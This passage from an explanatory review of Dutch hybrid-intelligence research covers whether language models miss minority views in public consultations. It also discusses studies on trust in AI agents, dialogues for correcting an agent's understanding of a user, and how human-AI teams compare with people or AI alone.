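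None of the systems reliably gave lower scores to matches that annotators disputed, as a cautious system would. The correlation between a system's scores and the annotators' agreement never exceeded 0.21. ChatGPT also did considerably worse on comments from one of the three websites in Perspectrum than on those from the other two.

ChatGPT was much better at writing arguments than at matching them. Yet on the Covid survey it came closest to the crowd workers' list when it had seen none of the comments. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT copying the citizens' style when it read their comments, while the workers had used more neutral language. If so, the scores partly measure style. A model can also score well by guessing what people usually say about lockdowns, so the scores are a poor test of whether a summary contains anything unexpected.

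### Choosing who labels the data

Minority views can also disappear when people label a model's training data. If two annotators consider a comment hateful and one does not, researchers usually keep the majority's label. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) extends active learning so that the software chooses who labels an example as well as which example to label. One version picks the annotator who has most often used the label that is rarest so far. Another picks the annotator whose earlier examples differ most from the new one.

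The method worked best on 990 chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by about 73 people. It needed up to 38% fewer labels than training on all the data. For the tenth of annotators whom the model predicted worst, the best F1 score was 0.184, which is still low but better than the 0.123 from training on all the data.

Choosing the annotators made little difference for tweets about morality and comments containing hate speech, which had only three or four labels each. The software can't find a dissenting view if none of those few annotators dissents. The experiments also reused existing labels, so they did not test whether the right annotators would be available when needed. The programme paid for part of this work, whose authors were at Leiden, Delft, the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and the University of Stuttgart.

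### The thesis's conclusion

Van der Meer defended the thesis on 26 March 2025. It concludes that language models represent majority opinions well but are unreliable with new or rare ones, and can miss up to half of the arguments that few people make. They should therefore help people read public comments rather than replace those readers. Software can search large collections for varied comments, while people interpret what it finds. Van der Meer considers more human oversight necessary as tasks become more abstract.

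The propositions that accompany the thesis are blunter. One is that "Large Language Models lack the capacity to find diversity in opinions". This claim is broader than the experiments support, because they used ChatGPT models from around 2023 and left out GPT-4 because of its cost. Another is that hybrid systems need less human involvement than systems using AI alone. That made sense when automatic methods had to be trained on thousands of labelled examples, but it is no longer true of models that can do the task from written instructions.

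The thesis also gives a reason for involving people that does not depend on the models' weaknesses. Some HyEnA workers reported more sympathy for the people whose comments they had read. Van der Meer sees this as a possible benefit for public debate and suggests inviting citizens to do the analysis. The evidence so far consists of remarks from crowd workers, and Van der Meer acknowledges in the thesis summary that it is still difficult to show that hybrid methods improve discussions.

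In Leiden University's *This is how artificial and human intelligence work together to strengthen democracy* (2025), Jonker raised a different limit, which better summaries cannot overcome. An inclusive consultation also has to reach people who lack digital skills, do not speak the language or distrust the government, so someone must go door to door.

### Do newer models still need human readers?

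The most thorough later experiment, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Its researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions from people in the United States. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on criteria including how well it represented their view. The researchers used these ratings to train a smaller model that could judge many more summaries.

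The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who answered "yes" less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes life. Because of how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.08 is equivalent to about two-thirds of a point on the raters' five-point scale. When they divided people at random, the gap almost vanished.

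People who felt they were in a minority did not always hold unusual opinions. One wrote only that more data on tariffs was needed. The researchers therefore also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs would restart conversations about race. The two groups shared fewer than 10% of their members, but most models also represented these unusual opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04.

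This supports van der Meer's concern, though the judging model's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48). More importantly, the experiment shows that the models favoured common views, but it included no summaries written by people, so it can't show whether human readers would have done better. The experts who analysed the Covid survey missed ten of the 40 arguments that they and HyEnA found between them.

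Other comparisons have mixed results. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), GPT-4o missed three of the nine themes that human researchers found, and put less emphasis on emotional distress and personal context. The results in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) are more encouraging. A workflow based on language models analysed Reddit posts and found 16 of the 22 themes that appeared in authoritative reports, as well as some that the reports lacked. The model may have missed the other six themes, or Reddit users may not have discussed them.

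Newer systems also give people a different role. *Traceable by Design* (2026), from Utrecht University, describes software for analysing the 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on consumer protection online, too many for people to read in full. *When Models Disagree* (2026) compares how several models interpret the same public comments and uses the differences to help people interpret the comments themselves. This seems a better use of people's time than reading a small sample, because they can concentrate on the comments that are hard to classify.

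The original case for using human readers in HyEnA is much weaker than in 2022 because, as with Axies, a current model can read every comment. Having the model extract the arguments from each comment separately would be better than asking it for one summary of everything. In the 2025 experiment, the summaries stopped improving after about 100 opinions, and a list made comment by comment can keep an argument that only one person gave.

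As with lists of values, people still have to check which arguments are the same. Merging two arguments can erase a minority view as completely as overlooking it. HyEnA's crowd workers often disagreed about which arguments matched, so a council should show the merged list to some of the citizens who wrote the comments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also calls for human oversight and for methods that do not turn different perspectives into a false consensus.

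The newest models in the 2025 experiment are now more than a year old, and models from late 2026 may well have closed some of the gap. Researchers could check this directly with the Covid survey by giving such a model all the motivations, counting how many of the 40 known arguments it finds, and asking people to judge any new ones.

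## Agents that people can correct and rightly trust

Much of Delft's work concerns one person working with one agent, a program that gives advice or acts on someone's behalf. The agent can misunderstand what the person wants, or the person can misjudge what the agent can do. Either mistake makes the two less likely to achieve more together than they could alone.

### Shared values and trust

People tend to trust others who share their values. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) tested whether they also tend to trust agents that do. The 89 participants, aged 22 to 32, filled in a questionnaire about Schwartz's ten general values. Each participant then met five agents. The first promoted the participant's two most important values, the second the next two, and so on down to the two least important.

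The task was to rescue a hostage from a building. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, and then added suggestions that expressed their values. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told the participant to hand the kidnapper over to the police, but let them choose their equipment.

After each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it. The first agent was meant to seem the most similar, but the second and third got higher ratings. The researchers therefore ignored the intended order and compared the two sets of ratings. Participants tended to trust an agent more when its values seemed closer to their own, with a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean that the two ratings always rise together. Perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust.

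This correlation does not show that shared values cause trust. Participants rated similarity and trust one after the other, and someone who liked an agent's advice could have rated it highly on both. The paper names no funder, so there is no basis for crediting it to the Hybrid Intelligence programme.

The researchers suspect that the intended order failed because people's general values poorly predict what matters to them in a hostage rescue. Many participants who felt closer to the second agent, which promoted values such as security during the rescue, had ranked self-direction or universalism (concern for all people and for nature) near the top in the questionnaire. The same problem led the Axies team to look for context-specific values.

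Risk probably affects trust too. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), which combines simulations with a user study, reports that people lost trust in a robot with values different from their own mainly when the risk was high. Even with shared values, trust stayed low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, because the robot seemed too cautious.

### When trust is appropriate

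People can trust an agent more than it deserves. All the agents in the hostage experiment had the same information, so participants lost nothing by following the one they liked best. In practice, an agent can share a person's values and still be bad at its job. Developers can also give an agent whatever values they choose. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) gave language-model agents different values and found that they tended to give higher trust scores to agents with values like their own. A company could give an agent its customers' values to win their trust in a poor product.

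*Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure appropriate trust and tested which explanations produce it. The Hybrid Intelligence Centre and the European project Humane AI Net paid for part of the work.

The 160 participants looked at photographs of food and chose one of four calorie counts for each dish. An agent then gave its own answer with an explanation. Participants ticked a box if they thought the agent could estimate the calories better than they could, then decided whose answer to submit. They earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. The agent was right about 11 of the 15 dishes.

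Trust in the agent is appropriate when three conditions hold together:

T(human → agent) > B(TW_human), TW_human ≤ TW_agent, and selection = agent

T is how much the person trusts the agent with the task, and B(TW_human) is how good the person believes their own ability to be. TW, or trustworthiness, is how close each answer is to the correct one. Trusting the agent is appropriate when the person believes it is better, it is in fact at least as good, and the person chooses it. Trusting and choosing oneself is appropriate under the reverse conditions.

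Suppose a dish contains 97 calories, and the participant guesses 66 and the agent 143. The participant is off by 31 calories and the agent by 46, so a participant who trusts the agent and chooses its answer has over-trusted it. The researchers count trusting one answer but submitting the other as inconsistency, whether the outcome is good or bad.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The baseline gave only the source of the data and the result. The other three each added one thing: how unsure the agent was (honesty), how it had reached its answer (transparency), or where bias might have entered (fairness). In one fairness explanation, participants were warned that only Western annotators, none of them a chef, had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry.

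| Share of choices | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Inconsistent, good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Inconsistent, bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Under-trust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Over-trust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

Only the fairness explanations significantly increased appropriate trust, but most of that increase came from a fall in inconsistent choices that had turned out well anyway. People submitted the better answer, or one that was equally good, in 74.5% of choices with the baseline and 77.0% with the fairness explanations (the sum of the first two rows). The fairness explanations mainly brought people's stated trust into line with their choices and did little to improve the choices.

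The method may also explain some of the inconsistency. An unticked box counted as trust in oneself, so anyone who forgot to tick it and then chose the agent appeared inconsistent. One participant admitted to saying one thing and doing another just to see what would happen.

Participants also rated their trust in the agent from 0 to 100 after each dish. Compared with the baseline, the honesty explanations raised these ratings by about eight points when the agent had been wrong and about three when it had been right, but they barely changed how often trust was appropriate. A developer who measured only the level of trust would have chosen the honesty explanations over the fairness ones.

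### Correcting the agent

Someone who notices that an agent's advice is wrong also needs a way to correct it. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a conversation in which a user and an agent correct the agent's understanding of what the user wants. The Hybrid Intelligence programme funded this work by researchers at Delft, Leiden and Twente.

In their example, John has asked an agent to remind him to exercise. He later tells it that he doesn't like the schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. John says he hasn't, but wants more variety, and the agent asks what he would like to include. He asks for swimming and for more random suggestions, and the agent agrees.

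If the agent had relied only on John's behaviour, it might have inferred from his skipped sessions that he no longer cared about exercise. This is a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers people's goals from what they do. The technique requires no effort from the user, but it learns from present behaviour, and people use a coaching agent because they want to behave differently.

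The two approaches can also work together. In the researchers' plan, either the user or the agent can start the conversation, so an agent that notices John skipping sessions can ask him why. John and the agent first discuss the support, for instance whether to move a session. If necessary, the agent then asks about John's reasons and values and updates its model of him.

Chen and colleagues held two online focus groups with 13 adults (average age 26) to find out how people would feel about such conversations. The participants read six scenarios in which an agent's support did not fit, along with dialogues that might fix the problem. Many of the dialogues annoyed them. They felt judged when the agent mentioned unhealthy food, and one said that the suggestion of a "bland diet" felt like a punishment. They wanted the agent to show empathy, offer alternatives and explain its advice.

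Participants responded especially badly to questions about values, which they found confusing or annoying, although learning about such things directly is one of the main reasons for having the dialogue. The researchers don't yet know whether the questions were too abstract, too personal or badly timed. Participants often asked why the system could not simply learn from their behaviour, but some disliked the idea of being tracked. The researchers suspect that an agent that tracks people less has to ask them more questions or make more mistakes.

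Nobody in the study used a working agent, so the study cannot show whether a dialogue gives an agent a more accurate picture than behaviour does, or whether people would still answer the agent's questions after a month.

Large language models have since made the conversation much easier to build. For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Delft and the Polytechnic University of Turin asked 12 people who used such models as research assistants to keep a diary of replies that didn't fit. In workshops, the participants then designed ways to respond, including sliders, maps and deliberately not using the model. They had experienced the problems mostly as unexpected answers or failures in the task or the social exchange, and less as violations of abstract values. An agent would probably do better to ask what was wrong with a particular reply than what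 the user values in life.

### Norms

John's schedule works as a norm that serves the value of health. The dialogue changed the norm but not the value. Chen and colleagues build on earlier work by Tielman, Jonker and Birna van Riemsdijk on deriving norms from a person's actions, values and context.

Other norms come from the people around the user, and the user cannot change them just by asking the agent. Van Riemsdijk, who co-wrote the dialogue study, had a separate project on such norms, funded by a Vidi grant from NWO. Jonker describes its goal as "Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners" that adapt their behaviour to people's norms and values. The project combined logic with quantitative techniques to work out how far an agent can guarantee that it will follow a norm, and what it should do when it cannot or should not follow one.

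An agent that reminds people to take medicine might follow the norm of staying silent during meetings. If a user with diabetes misses a dose of insulin during a meeting, the agent should probably break this norm and speak up. A dialogue can establish this exception in advance, but the agent still has to recognise when it applies.

### What makes a good team

A team needs more than trust and correction. Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024) sought a fuller list of those needs in *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*. The seven authors, later named as the programme's taskforce, started from the Team Diagnostic Survey, a questionnaire that organisations use to find the strengths and weaknesses of human teams.

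In May 2023, 50 researchers working on hybrid intelligence discussed how well the survey's 22 properties fit four teams. The teams were warehouse workers with robots, a viewer with a recommender system such as Netflix's, a researcher with an AI assistant, and a shepherd with dogs, the comparison Jonker had used in 2020. Seven attributes of a good team were derived from their answers.

| Attribute | Meaning |
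|---|---|
| Boundedness | Members can identify one another and know who has which role |
| Interdependence | Members depend on one another and have ways to communicate and coordinate |
| Competency | The team has the skills it needs, and members know each other's strengths and weaknesses |
| Purposefulness | The goals matter to the people involved, and all members know them |
| Initiative | Members can work independently and act without waiting for instructions |
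| Normativity | Members know the team's norms and adjust their behaviour to them |
| Effectiveness | Users are satisfied, the team improves over time, and its members learn |

The shepherd and dogs scored 4.4 out of 5 for interdependence, while the three human-AI teams scored between 2.0 and 2.8. Participants explained that the people could do the job without the AI, which could do nothing without them. That last point has dated quickly, since AI agents now finish many tasks alone. Participants also struggled to apply human terms such as rewards, coaching and effort to machines.

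The evidence behind the list is thin. Only 15 of the 50 researchers completed a questionnaire, and each answered a third of the questions about properties, so a property that "all" participants considered important was supported by five people. In the 2026 journal version, Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the model further through competitions in which entrants used it to write scenarios. Under the rules of one competition, *HI Comp 2024* (2024), entrants had to write best and worst cases, which the organisers judged. The 48 scenarios supported the relevance of the attributes, but because the teams in them were imagined, they can't show whether real teams with these attributes work better.

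In *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) used a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers to develop guidelines for teams of people and language-model agents. Ten more experts then tried the guidelines, and their responses suggest that the guidelines can help prevent problems in workplace teams.

A good team also has to preserve an organisation's knowledge. *Towards Hybrid Intelligence in Learning Organizations* examines this at the Legal Desk, which gives legal advice in the Netherlands. Stephanie Tan and Jonker of Delft, with two co-authors from outside the university, applied six existing design principles: addition, relevance, substitution, diversity, collaboration and explanation. They found that an organisation has to keep balancing how much AI and people each contribute and how they work together over time. They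 therefore added two principles, human oversight and collaborative reflection, in which people actively manage what the organisation knows. For example, if software answered every routine question, new advisers might never gain the experience they need to answer difficult ones.

### Teams compared with people or AI alone

The programme's founding definition requires goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. *The future of human-AI collaboration* (2021) gives a definition that is easier to test, requiring people and machines together to get better results than either could separately. Many comparisons test the combination against only one of the two. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), for instance, cites research in which mixed teams could score higher than all-human teams, but this does not show how well the AI would have done by itself.

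In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. This shortfall was clearest in decision-making tasks, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

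In the calorie experiment, the agent was right about 11 dishes and wrong about four. To beat it, a participant had to keep nearly all of the right answers and correct some of the wrong ones, which meant knowing when the agent was wrong. Appropriate trust is therefore necessary for this kind of team to outperform its better member.

Two newer studies are more encouraging, but neither compared the human-AI team with AI alone. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), another meta-analysis, found strong evidence that people perform about as well with an agent as with another person. In a 2025 field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it.

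That comparison has become more important since 2024. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, the programme's aim gets harder to reach as AI improves, because people outperform AI at fewer tasks.

The programme could fairly object that many of the older experiments involved very little collaboration. A person saw a recommendation and accepted or rejected it, with no chance to discuss it or correct the system. But the programme would still have to show that richer collaboration does better, and the alignment dialogues and the quality model have not yet been tested for this.

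The programme could also reply that performance is only one measure of a team. The quality model includes members' satisfaction and learning, and the Legal Desk might reasonably accept slower answers now to preserve its expertise. But a team that is pleasant to work in and slower than its software does not meet the founding definition, unless the programme counts learning as one of the goals and measures it.

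A better reply is that in some tasks the person decides what counts as success. However capable an agent is, it cannot learn that John would rather swim unless he tells it or shows it, so it makes no sense to compare John with the agent working alone. The same is true of a town's choices about wind turbines, but not of counting calories, where the right answer does not depend on who is asking.
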